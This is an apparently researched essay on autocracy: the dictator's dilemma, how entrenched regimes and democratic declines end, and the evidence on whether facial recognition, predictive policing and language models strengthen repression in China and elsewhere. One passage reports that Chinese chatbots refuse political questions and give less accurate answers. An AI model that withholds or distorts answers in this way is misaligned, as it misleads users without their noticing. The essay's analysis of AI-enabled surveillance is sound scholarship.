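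Fear protects autocrats, but it also keeps them from learning what people think of them. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe 1998) illustrates this with the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music, but he couldn't find out whether their praise was sincere.

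Wintrobe argued that the more people fear a ruler, the less he knows about them, and so the more reason he has to feel insecure. Ceaușescu is the usual example. In December 1989, four days before his death, he held a rally in Bucharest expecting support, and film of the event shows his shock when the crowd jeered.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) agree in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* that repression hides discontent, but doubt that it always makes a ruler less secure. In their model, the public always cheers a popular ruler, and cheers an unpopular one more often if his regime is more repressive. The ruler can stop any challenge by mobilising his security forces. This takes resources, but fewer in a more repressive regime, because the forces are already in place. If he doesn't mobilise, the opposition can challenge him, and it wins if he is unpopular.

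Suppose a ruler has a 40 percent chance of being popular, and the opposition will challenge him if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that he isn't. All the numbers here are invented. The burden of mobilising is given as a share of what power is worth to him.

| Repression | Chance that an unpopular ruler hears cheers | Chance that a ruler who hears cheers is popular | Cost of mobilising | What happens after cheers |
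|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 87% | 80% | No mobilisation and no challenge |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 60% | No mobilisation, and the opposition challenges |
| Severe | 90% | 43% | 30% | The ruler mobilises and faces no challenge |

Under mild repression the cheers are believable, so nobody challenges the ruler. Under severe repression they are a poor guide to his support, so he mobilises every time, often unnecessarily. The moderately repressive ruler is in most danger. He expects mobilising to do him more harm than good, so he gambles that the cheers are sincere and loses power 43 percent of the time. If the crowd jeers, all three rulers know they are unpopular, so they mobilise and survive.

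So a ruler can make himself safer by becoming more repressive, provided he gets through the dangerous middle range. Wintrobe's conclusion holds for some dictators but not all. The model leaves out the possibility that under severe repression, security forces also hide what they think and may refuse to act when the ruler calls on them.

Rulers also need honest information to govern. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials afraid of missing their targets reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took grain based on these reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

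Egorov and Sonin, in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, describe how such mistakes can lead to more repression and more mistakes. Repression makes a ruler safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he falls, since his victims will want revenge. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty rather than competence. They give worse advice and are less able to stop a bad decision, and the ruler needs more repression to survive the results. This process is self-undermining, but it may be very slow. Bad information leads to bad government much more reliably than it leads to the ruler's fall. Mao Zedong stayed in power after the famine until he died in 1976, and his party outlasted him.

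### Elections, parties and a little press freedom

An election with some real competition can reveal information about a ruler's popularity that a cheering crowd can't. In the moderate case above, the opposition will give up only if it is at least 80 percent sure that the ruler is popular, but cheers make it only 57 percent sure. Suppose he then holds an election that a popular ruler always wins and an unpopular one wins by fraud a third of the time. A victory makes the opposition 80 percent sure, which is just enough for it to give up. His chance of survival without mobilising rises from 57 to 71 percent. If he stole every election, a victory would reveal nothing about his popularity. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that admitting observers and opposition candidates is one way for an autocrat to commit himself to an election that people will partly believe.

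The ruler also has to accept that he might lose. Drawing on data from 259 autocracies, Knutsen, Nygård and Wig argue in *Autocratic Elections* that elections help autocracies survive in the long run, by helping them win over some opponents and repress others. But each election is dangerous when it is held, because it gives scattered opponents a date on which to act together.

Parties and legislatures can help a ruler and his allies trust each other. Suppose a ruler promises his allies a share of the country's oil revenue, and one year they receive nothing. The price of oil may have collapsed, or he may have kept the money. Allies who can't tell the difference may rebel against a ruler who has done nothing wrong. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that regular meetings of a politburo or legislature reduce such mistakes by letting allies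 see how the ruler is governing. They found that rulers with these institutions stayed in office longer and were less vulnerable to economic downturns.

However, these institutions restrain a ruler only while his allies could still overthrow him. Boix and Svolik expect him to abandon the institutions once he becomes strong enough. China's top leaders met regularly and followed formal rules on retirement and succession for about two decades from the 1990s. But in 2018, after Xi Jinping had purged many senior officials and officers, China abolished the limit on presidential terms, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader.

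Ruling parties can also reward people who wait. Magaloni argues in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008) that parties and elections make a dictator's promises to his allies more believable. A politician who misses a promotion this year has less reason to plot if the party will offer other posts later. Mexico's single-term presidency gave ambitious men a new chance every six years. A party with branches in every town can also collect complaints, though its local officials have the same reasons to hide bad news as everyone else.

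A ruler can learn what his officials won't tell him by letting journalists report it. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2009 that dictators with little oil need this more, because their revenue depends on a productive economy, which requires competent officials. They found that the media were less free in autocracies with more oil. Peter Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014) describes how the Chinese government has at times let reporters expose corrupt local officials while protecting national leaders from criticism, and has tightened the limits when discontent was high.

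Readers learn from these reports too. An article about one poisoned river may help the government decide which official to dismiss, but it also shows people in other polluted towns that others have the same problem. Digital surveillance appeals to rulers partly because it could inform them without informing the public.

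## How do entrenched orders end, and how often?

The revolutionary regimes in the Soviet Union and Mexico lasted more than seventy years, but both fell. Most attempts to concentrate power end much sooner. The best figures come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate countries' political institutions. V-Dem combines the ratings into an index of electoral democracy from 0 to 1.

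### How often declines in democracy reverse

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses the index to find every substantial decline in democracy since 1900. A decline begins when a country's score drops by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total drop reaches 0.10. It ends when the score rises clearly or stays flat for five years. If a rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years of the last drop, the decline and the rise count as one episode, now usually called a U-turn.

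By this definition, 98 of the 204 declines that had ended by 2022 (48 percent) reversed. In the published version (2025), which adds a year of data, the share is 52 percent since 1900 and 73 percent over the last 30 years. In about 90 percent of the U-turns, democracy returned to its earlier level or rose above it.

These figures somewhat overstate recovery. A country counts as having "returned" to its earlier level if it ends up within 0.10 of it, so one that fell from 0.60 to 0.42 and recovered to 0.52 would qualify after regaining little more than half of what it lost. The recent rate of reversal is also probably too high, because a decline counts as finished as soon as a country rebounds, but only after five years if the country settles into dictatorship. In the 2024 version, 32 of the 46 declines that had ended since the mid-1990s were reversals, but another 40 were still under way.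 If none of those 40 reverses, the share of reversals will fall from 70 percent to 37 percent.

Nord and colleagues call the five-year limit arbitrary but reasonable, since most countries hold an election within that time. Still, it can lead to very similar cases being classified differently. Argentina had military dictatorships from 1966 to 1973 and from 1976 to 1983. Only the first counts as a U-turn, because in the second case six years passed between the end of the decline and the start of the recovery.

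The average turnaround comes about five years after the decline begins, so many of these governments had little time to entrench themselves. Nord and Lindberg (2025) studied only declines that began in democracies. Democracy broke down in roughly 80 percent of them but often came back, and 46 percent of all the declines ended in a U-turn after a breakdown.

### Do the recoveries last?

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, object that many U-turns have little to do with democracy. Of the 68 countries' episodes that returned to roughly their starting level, 36 began and ended below the threshold for democracy. The count also mixes events as different as the liberation of the Netherlands from German occupation and Argentina's recoveries from military coups.

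They then checked whether countries that had returned to democracy stayed democratic for five years without their score falling by more than 0.05. About four in five recoveries before 1994 passed this test. Of the 21 since then, five were too recent to judge and only two passed, those in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year. The test is strict, because V-Dem itself ignores declines smaller than 0.10, so some of the countries that failed may have had only a minor setback.

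New governments inherit the old regime's appointees and its powers, and they may find those powers useful. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena defeated President Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2015 after promising to limit the presidency. Rajapaksa's loyalists stayed on in many institutions, and in 2018 Sirisena tried to make Rajapaksa prime minister. Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency in 2019 and held it until mass protests drove him out in 2022.

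*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures, which run to the end of 2025, before Hungary's election. Democracy was declining in 44 countries and improving in 18, of which ten were U-turns. In five of those ten, including Brazil and Poland, the decline stopped before democracy broke down, though Poland's score was still below its 2015 level. Zambia still technically counts as a U-turn, although it regained democracy in 2022 and lost it again in 2025.

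### Splits among insiders

Allies rarely remove a long-serving ruler on their own. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers 181 autocrats, excluding monarchs, who held power between 1992 and 2019. Of those who had ruled for at least 20 years, 31 percent died in office, revolts removed 24 percent, and coups removed only 10 percent. But insiders often decide whether a revolt succeeds, as Romania's army did in 1989, and visible disagreement among them encourages protest.

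A split may also replace a ruler without ending the order. Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned as president of Kazakhstan in 2019 after 29 years, but kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. When protests over fuel prices spread across the country in January 2022, his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, took the chairmanship from him and arrested the former intelligence chief. Officials quickly declared loyalty to Tokayev, and Kazakhstan remained an autocracy.

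In Portugal, a split between the government and part of its army ended a dictatorship that had lasted nearly half a century. Army officers had spent years fighting colonial wars in Africa and no longer thought Portugal could win them. They overthrew the government in April 1974. Crowds came out to support them, and the country held free elections a year later.

### Mass protest

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, 2011) examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. It found that 53 percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

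Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that their success rate peaked at about 65 percent in the 1990s and had fallen below 34 percent since 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at about 8 percent. Chenoweth suggests that recent movements have been smaller and have relied too much on street marches, which put less pressure on a government than strikes do. The average campaign's peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent in the 2010s. Governments have also become better at dividing and discrediting movements.

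Many of the governments most vulnerable to protest fell around 1990, so later movements may have faced tougher opponents on average, which could explain part of the decline.

### Defeat in war

A lost war can discredit a government and divide its army. Argentina's last military junta invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, surrendered them to Britain in June, and gave way to an elected government the following year. But Saddam Hussein survived his defeat in Kuwait in 1991, because enough of his forces stayed loyal to crush the uprisings that followed.

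Defeat in war changes an entrenched order far more when the victor occupies the country. After 1945, the American occupation of Japan made landlords sell most of their rented land to the tenants who farmed it. The share of Japan's farmland worked by tenants fell from nearly half to about a tenth. Unlike a Japanese government, the occupiers did not need the support of politicians close to the landlords. But they did need officials to run the country, and most of the civil service kept its power.

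### The death of the ruler

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also studied all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* compares what followed these deaths with what followed when autocrats left office in other ways.

| | After a natural death | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime still in power a year later | 87% | 43% |
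| Regime still in power five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

A ruler's inner circle has a lot to lose from a fight over the succession, so it usually agrees on a replacement. When Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, died in 2016 after 25 years in power, the prime minister took over smoothly, although the constitution gave the post to the chairman of the senate. About 22 percent of regimes without a strong party or army to manage the succession collapsed when the ruler died, compared with 6 percent of the others.

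The comparison exaggerates how harmless a ruler's death is to the regime. The other exits include revolts and coups, which often aim to bring down the regime as well as the ruler. And nobody managed to remove the rulers who died in office, so their regimes were probably stronger than average to begin with.

Assassination attempts offer a fairer comparison, because luck often decides whether the target survives. Of the 298 publicly reported attempts on national leaders since 1875, 59 succeeded. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. So individual rulers do matter to some regimes, although a sudden killing may cause more disorder than an illness that gives insiders time to prepare.

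### How one-party rule ended in the American South

Several of these pressures can build up over decades. The order that Southern Democrats built after Reconstruction was still intact in 1940, when about 3 percent of Black adults in the South were registered to vote. None of the 11 former Confederate states elected a Republican senator by popular vote until 1961.

Farm machinery made control of Black workers less valuable to Southern planters. In 1944 a Mississippi planter, Howell Hopson, demonstrated a mechanical cotton picker that did the work of about 50 people at roughly an eighth of the cost. Machines harvested less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue in *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999) that planters had kept workers dependent on them for housing, credit and protection, and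 that Southern congressmen had blocked welfare programmes that would have weakened this dependence. As planters came to need fewer workers, they had less reason to object to such programmes. This corresponds to a smaller prize for winning in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

Meanwhile, about six million Black Southerners moved to the North and West between 1910 and 1970. Mechanisation pushed some of them out, but migration also encouraged planters to mechanise. Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu showed this second effect by studying the Mississippi flood of 1927. Black workers left the flooded counties in large numbers, and landowners there went on to mechanise faster than those in similar counties that hadn't flooded.

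Black Southerners who moved north could vote there, which gave Northern politicians a reason to care about the South. Alvaro Calderon, Vasiliki Fouka and Marco Tabellini found that members of Congress became more supportive of civil rights when their districts received more Black migrants between 1940 and 1960, as did some white voters in those districts.

The federal courts put legal pressure on the South from outside. Southern Democrats had let only white people vote in their primaries, which decided nearly every election. The Supreme Court prohibited this in *Smith v. Allwright* (1944), and by 1952 about 20 percent of Black adults in the South were registered to vote. But court rulings achieved little where local officials could ignore them. Ten years after the Court ruled segregated schools unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), only about 1 percent of Black children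 in the former Confederate states attended school with white children.

Protest helped bring in the rest of the federal government. In March 1965, state troopers in Selma, Alabama, beat people marching for the right to vote, and television showed the attack nationwide. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that summer. The act suspended literacy tests in most of the Deep South and let federal officials register voters. It also required places with a record of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their election rules. In Mississippi, Black registration rose from about 7 percent before the act to 60 percent in 1967.

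Mechanisation weakened the planters' interest in the old order, but it can't explain the whole change. White officials fought the Voting Rights Act long after machines had replaced most pickers, and many white voters who had never owned a plantation supported them. Federal action was therefore essential, and it depended on migrants' votes and on protesters who made the violence visible. Landowners kept their land throughout, and party competition returned slowly. Republicans did not win a majority of Southern House seats until 1994.

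### Why collapse takes people by surprise

In early 1989 hardly anyone expected the communist governments of Eastern Europe to fall within the year. The economist Timur Kuran explained why in *Now Out of Never* (1991). When citizens pretend to support a government, which Kuran calls preference falsification, they mislead their rulers and also hide their discontent from one another. Each person also has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before he or she will join.

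Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first protests alone. The second needs one other protester, so she joins. Two protesters are enough for the third to join, and eventually all ten are protesting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first would still protest, but nobody would join him because everyone else would need at least two protesters.

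The two groups have average thresholds of 4.5 and 4.6, so even a perfect opinion poll would hardly distinguish them. Yet the first group overthrows its government, while only one person protests in the second. The second group is also much closer to revolt than it looks. If one visitor from another town joined the lone protester, the crowd of two would bring in both people with thresholds of 2, and everyone else would follow.

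East Germany's revolution grew in much this way. In Leipzig, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October 1989, and the security forces let them pass. Several hundred thousand were marching by early November, just before the Berlin Wall opened. A few months later, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year before the peaceful revolution, they had expected it. Five percent said yes, 18 percent said yes but not so fast, and 76 percent said it had surprised them completely.

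Kuran's model explains why revolutions are hard to predict, but the model is hard to test for the same reason. Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, and after a revolution people have good reason to exaggerate how much they had hated the old regime. Thresholds also change. Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue Eastern Europe's governments, so protest became less dangerous for everyone at once. We can therefore use base rates to estimate roughly how often orders end, but not to predict which will end next.

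### Does great inequality end only in violence?

An order can fall while the same people stay rich. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argued that only four kinds of violent shock have ever greatly reduced economic inequality: wars that mobilise whole societies, revolutions that transform them, the collapse of states, and deadly epidemics. In Japan, the richest 1 percent's share of all income fell from about 20 percent in 1938 to about 6 percent in 1945. After the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, workers became scarce and their wages rose.

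Such shocks don't always reduce inequality, and Scheidel doesn't claim that they do. The economic historian Guido Alfani found that wealth became more equal in northern Italy after the Black Death but not after the plague of 1630, which was also devastating. By then, rich families had adopted inheritance rules that kept more of their estates intact when the owners died. Alfani's finding shows that a well-entrenched elite can protect its wealth even from an extreme disaster.

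Others think violence mattered less. In *Richer and More Equal* (2024), the economist Daniel Waldenström argues that wealth in Western countries became more equal during the twentieth century mainly because ordinary people acquired homes and pensions, not because war destroyed the fortunes of the rich. The change continued for decades after 1945 and also happened in Sweden, which fought in neither world war. Scheidel would answer that the high taxes and strong unions of those decades resulted partly from the wars, and that the wars affected neutral countries too.

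Whether peaceful reforms are evidence against Scheidel depends largely on how long after a war we can still attribute changes to it. If a pension law from 1960 counts as an effect of the Second World War, hardly any peaceful reform in modern Europe could count against him. Inequality fell in most of Latin America in the 2000s without a major war or revolution, but Scheidel considers the fall too small and too recent to refute him.

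### Which orders get studied

Historians have written a great deal about the closure of Venice's Great Council because the order it created lasted five centuries. A similar attempt that failed within a month might have left no records. Even a complete list of the orders in existence today would give too much weight to durable ones. Suppose ten new regimes take power every year, of which nine last one year and one lasts 50. At any given time there will be nine short-lived regimes and 50 long-lived ones. A researcher who studied all 59 would find that 85 percent were long-lived, though only 10 percent of new regimes are.

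Studies of reversal can have the opposite problem. V-Dem's count of U-turns starts with declines in democracy, so it misses countries such as North Korea that have never had much democracy to lose. Chenoweth's data include only protest movements that formed. Both leave out places where people are too frightened or too closely watched to begin resisting.

To estimate how often entrenchment succeeds, it is better to count everyone who tried, including those who failed. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by Kristin McKie on all leaders who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018. About a third of them tried to get around the limit, and roughly half of those who tried failed. The tactic looks almost infallible if we count only leaders who managed to extend their limits. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz identified 13 autocrats who did so between 1992 and 2009, and 12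 of them ruled for at least another decade or died in office.

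## Does AI make surveillance and repression more effective?

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s. That was roughly one person for every 75 residents. An equally dense network in China today would need about 19 million people. Computers can do part of this work much more cheaply, and there is fairly good evidence that facial recognition has helped Chinese police to limit unrest. The evidence on newer tools, including language models, is much weaker.

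### What the Stasi's informers cost East Germany

Most Stasi informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. The Stasi's district offices decided how many to recruit, although Berlin controlled almost everything else in East Germany. Adjacent counties in different districts could therefore be similar in most ways but have very different numbers of informers.

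Lichter and colleagues used these borders to estimate the effects of spying after Germany reunified in 1990. In the published version (2021), they conclude that heavier spying lastingly reduced trust in other people and in institutions. In the 2019 draft, they estimate that one standard deviation more informers (over a third of the average) reduced a person's income by €84 a month and added 1.4 percentage points to the share of time spent unemployed. The estimates could be wrong if the Stasi recruited more heavily in districts that already differed in other ways, such as by having a stronger opposition.

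Digital surveillance may damage trust less than in-person surveillance does, because nobody has to wonder which friend is an informer. In *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, Xu (2020) tested this in a survey experiment with over 500 Chinese students. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance did less harm to trust and to the regime's legitimacy. However, people's acceptance of digital surveillance may depend on not knowing how the state can use it. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) studied support for social credit, a government programme that rewards and punishes people based on records of their behaviour. Among 750 students, support fell when the researchers explained how the state could use the programme for repression.

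China still uses human informers. The political scientist Minxin Pei told Cheung (2024) that its political control depends more on the people who work for its surveillance state than on facial recognition and GPS tracking. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Pei estimates that around 1 percent of the population informs for the authorities, similar to the share that informed for the Stasi in East Germany.

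### From buying off opponents to arresting them

A ruler who can't tell committed opponents from people with milder complaints has a reason to provide welfare for everyone. Clinics and pensions won't win over committed opponents, but they may stop others from joining them. If the police can identify likely organisers, arresting them is cheaper than providing welfare for everyone. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that digital surveillance therefore leads rulers to spend more on targeted repression and less on welfare.

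Suppose a county has ten potential organisers, any one of whom could start a protest. If the police have a 50 percent chance of finding each of them, they will find all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If the chance is 95 percent, they will find all ten 60 percent of the time, and if it is 99 percent, they will do so 90 percent of the time. Arrests can therefore replace welfare as a way to prevent protest only when the police are very good at finding people.

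Xu tested the argument on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police surveillance system. Its first phase connected databases of residents to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the trip. About 40 prefectures finished this phase by 2005, before the other 280. Counties in these early prefectures then raised their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 4 to 12 percent more than other counties did, while their welfare spending grew more slowly.

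The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties finished installing between 2008 and 2012. Each of these counties then detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, compared with an average of 0.13. The gap had closed by 2017. Xu suggests this may be because the police had already arrested most dissidents, or because dissidents had learned to hide.

Security budgets also pay for ordinary policing, and the list of prisoners includes only cases that human rights groups heard about. Some of Xu's measures of buying people off, such as cotton production, are loose. But the results are consistent across two phases of the project and several kinds of spending, so the overall shift is more believable than any single figure.

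Digital technology also helps a ruler's opponents find each other and organise. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2023) uses a mathematical model that includes the benefits to both rulers and opponents. It concludes that technology may still strengthen a ruler's control by making it easier to repress opponents before they act.

### Did facial recognition reduce unrest in China?

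The best evidence on AI comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examines whether Chinese authorities buy facial recognition in response to unrest, whether the technology reduces later unrest, and whether the purchases help the companies that make it.

Beraja and colleagues searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies. About 28,000 of the contracts came from the police and other security agencies. One, in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people. They matched the contracts by place and date with 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news.

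Security agencies bought more after unrest. When a prefecture had one standard deviation more unrest in a quarter, or about 18 extra events, its agencies signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest.

A fast-growing city might have more protests and buy more technology without one causing the other, so the researchers also used weather as a source of chance variation in unrest. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city protest that day. The researchers used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with one another and with unrest elsewhere. Purchases also rose after the unrest that these conditions predicted, by about 1.2 to 1.3 contracts for the same increase in unrest.

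It is hard to test whether the technology works because agencies buy the most where they expect trouble, so places with a lot of facial recognition might have more protests even if it is effective. Beraja and colleagues looked at whether weather that tends to bring unrest had less effect in places with more facial recognition. One standard deviation more facial recognition in the hands of security agencies reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. When they measured facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did facial recognition in places such as hospitals and schools. Police departments that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

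This is good but not conclusive evidence that the technology helped. Although the weather was a matter of chance, earlier purchases of facial recognition weren't, so prefectures that had bought more may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The reduction of a quarter was only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis. News coverage could also have fallen where policing became stricter, although Beraja and colleagues argue that China doesn't usually censor reports of local unrest.

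### How repression helped the suppliers

Beraja and colleagues then followed companies that won their first security contract just after local unrest. Within two years, these companies had released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Around five of these were for commercial customers. The increase was smaller for companies whose first contract came from another public body in an area with similar unrest. One likely reason is that police work gave companies access to enormous collections of images, and software trained on them can also be useful to shops and banks.

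Beraja and colleagues call autocracy and AI innovation mutually reinforcing. Unrest leads the state to buy AI, which helps it suppress unrest, and the purchases help companies develop better AI that the state can buy later. If the process is strong enough, an autocracy could keep innovating without becoming more open, an outcome they call an "AI-tocracy".

The study supports each half of this feedback loop separately. It doesn't show that software developed thanks to police contracts was better at preventing later unrest, and a count of new products is weak evidence of their quality. Beraja and colleagues also don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

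### Exporting surveillance

Companies with these security contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies with other public contracts. The difference is large because very few exported at all. Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals among all the Chinese facial-recognition companies.

In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), the political scientist Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 countries, 63 of which used Chinese technology. About half of advanced democracies used such systems too, so a purchase alone is weak evidence of how a government will use the technology. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Beraja and co-authors, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. Their political institutions also tended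 to deteriorate around the time they bought it. But a government already planning a crackdown might buy the technology for that purpose, so the purchase could be a result of the decline as much as a cause.

Sellers' claims are a poor guide to whether exported systems work. The Chinese company Huawei said that crime had fallen sharply in parts of Kenya covered by its "safe city" system. In *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies checked this against police figures and found that by 2017 Nairobi was reporting more crime than before Huawei installed the system.

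### What language models add

Facial recognition can show that two people attended the same meeting, but not what they wrote to each other beforehand. Finding that out requires reading their messages, which language models make very cheap. A government that wants to check a billion posts a day would need a million human censors if each could check 1,000 a day. If a language model could check a post for a hundredth of a cent, the same work would cost $100,000 a day.

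In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples meant to help a language model flag sensitive material. The subjects included corruption, rural poverty and Taiwan. One example used an old saying about monkeys scattering when a tree falls, which can hint at the fall of a powerful person. A filter that looks for banned words would probably miss it. The leak didn't show who had built the system or how accurate it was.

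Chinese chatbots also censor their own answers. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. Users may not notice this censorship, particularly if they have no other source to compare the answers with.

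Reports from AI developers offer limited evidence of how officials use language models for monitoring. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to fix code for a social media monitoring tool, whose makers said it sent Chinese security services information about protests in Western countries. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user who wanted help with a proposal to track Uyghurs and others by comparing travel bookings with police records. In February 2026 it said a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign to intimidate critics abroad, which apparently involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

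These reports are good evidence of what some officials want to do, but they provide little evidence of what works. A proposal may never become a working system, OpenAI couldn't confirm that security services had used the monitoring tool, and none of the reports measures whether language models have reduced protest. Developers also see only their own customers, so a police department that runs an open-weight model on its own computers won't appear in their threat reports. These uses could therefore be far more common than the reports suggest.

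### Recognising a face and predicting a crime

Recognising a wanted person is much easier than predicting who will cause trouble. London's police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts from about three million faces scanned. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), on how AI can enable authoritarianism, draws on both Britain's use of the technology and China's systems in Xinjiang, where the government has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims.

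Police in Xinjiang use a predictive system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officers' reports. Leaked documents show that it flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in southern Xinjiang during a single week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. Human Rights Watch found that the system treated ordinary behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity, as suspicious. The system helped officials carry out mass detention, but there is no evidence that it could identify people who were planning violence.

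Predictive policing has also performed badly where outsiders could check it. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup compared 23,631 predictions made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, with later crime reports and found that fewer than 1 in 200 matched.

Rare behaviour is hard to predict even with a good system. Suppose a city of one million people contains 100 protest organisers, and a system flags 90 percent of them but also 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 90 organisers and about 10,000 other people. A censor can delete 10,000 harmless posts without much trouble, but arresting 10,000 harmless people takes a lot of police and may anger their families and friends, which can provoke the unrest that the arrests were meant to prevent.

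### When frightened people supply the data

The dictator's dilemma can affect AI systems too, because frightened people give them misleading data. Suppose 100,000 people in a city oppose the government and half of them say so online. After a wave of arrests, only 5,000 still do. A system that estimates opposition from online posts will show a 90 percent fall, even if nobody has changed their mind.

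In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts discuss how censorship affects AI trained on censored text. In an earlier study, they compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopaedia, with software trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia. The Baidu version associated "democracy" more closely with chaos, and the Wikipedia version more closely with stability. If a government used the Baidu version to analyse public opinion, the results would partly reflect its own propaganda.

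Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could make autocrats' decisions worse. Elections, newspapers and open criticism help democracies notice when an AI system is wrong. In an autocracy, officials may be afraid to question a system the ruler trusts, and the system's mistakes can shape the policies that produce its later data. For example, if a faulty prediction leads police to patrol one neighbourhood heavily, they will record more offences there, and the prediction will appear to be correct.

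Self-censorship is a serious problem for systems that try to work out what people think, but it matters much less for systems that record where people go. A frightened person can easily avoid criticising the government but can't easily avoid cameras, train stations and mobile phone masts. Censors can also train their software on the writing of Chinese speakers abroad, who have less to fear. AI may therefore help a ruler find known opponents while leaving him badly mistaken about how many opponents he has.

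### Who watches the ruler's watchers?

A surveillance agency can become dangerous to the ruler it serves. In 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot and killed President Park Chung-hee. Xu argues that digital surveillance reduces this danger because it needs fewer human agents and, by preventing protests, makes a ruler less dependent on soldiers to suppress them.

But it could also give the remaining agents more power. An agency that can search everyone's messages and movements can collect damaging information about the ruler's allies, or hide a plot from him. Zhou Yongkang, who oversaw China's domestic security until 2012, was one of the most senior officials purged under Xi Jinping. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2015 for bribery, abuse of power and leaking state secrets. A ruler can divide surveillance between rival agencies to protect himself, but if they don't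 share their data, each will miss more of what opponents are doing.

### Fewer protests don't mean more support

In November 2022, people in Shanghai, Beijing and many other Chinese cities protested against the government's strict Covid rules, some by holding up blank sheets of paper. China's surveillance system didn't prevent these protests. Afterwards the police used phone data and facial recognition to track down participants, and the protests soon stopped. Yet the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The protests were probably only part of the reason, since the virus was already spreading fast and the economy was suffering.

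The fall in unrest that Beraja and colleagues measured could likewise mean that people were more afraid, not more content. By arresting the first few protesters, the police can stop a crowd from growing large enough for people with higher protest thresholds to join. Those people may be just as willing to join as before, so if officers one day refused to act on the system's alerts, a crowd could form very quickly.

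## Could AI free rulers from needing people's cooperation?

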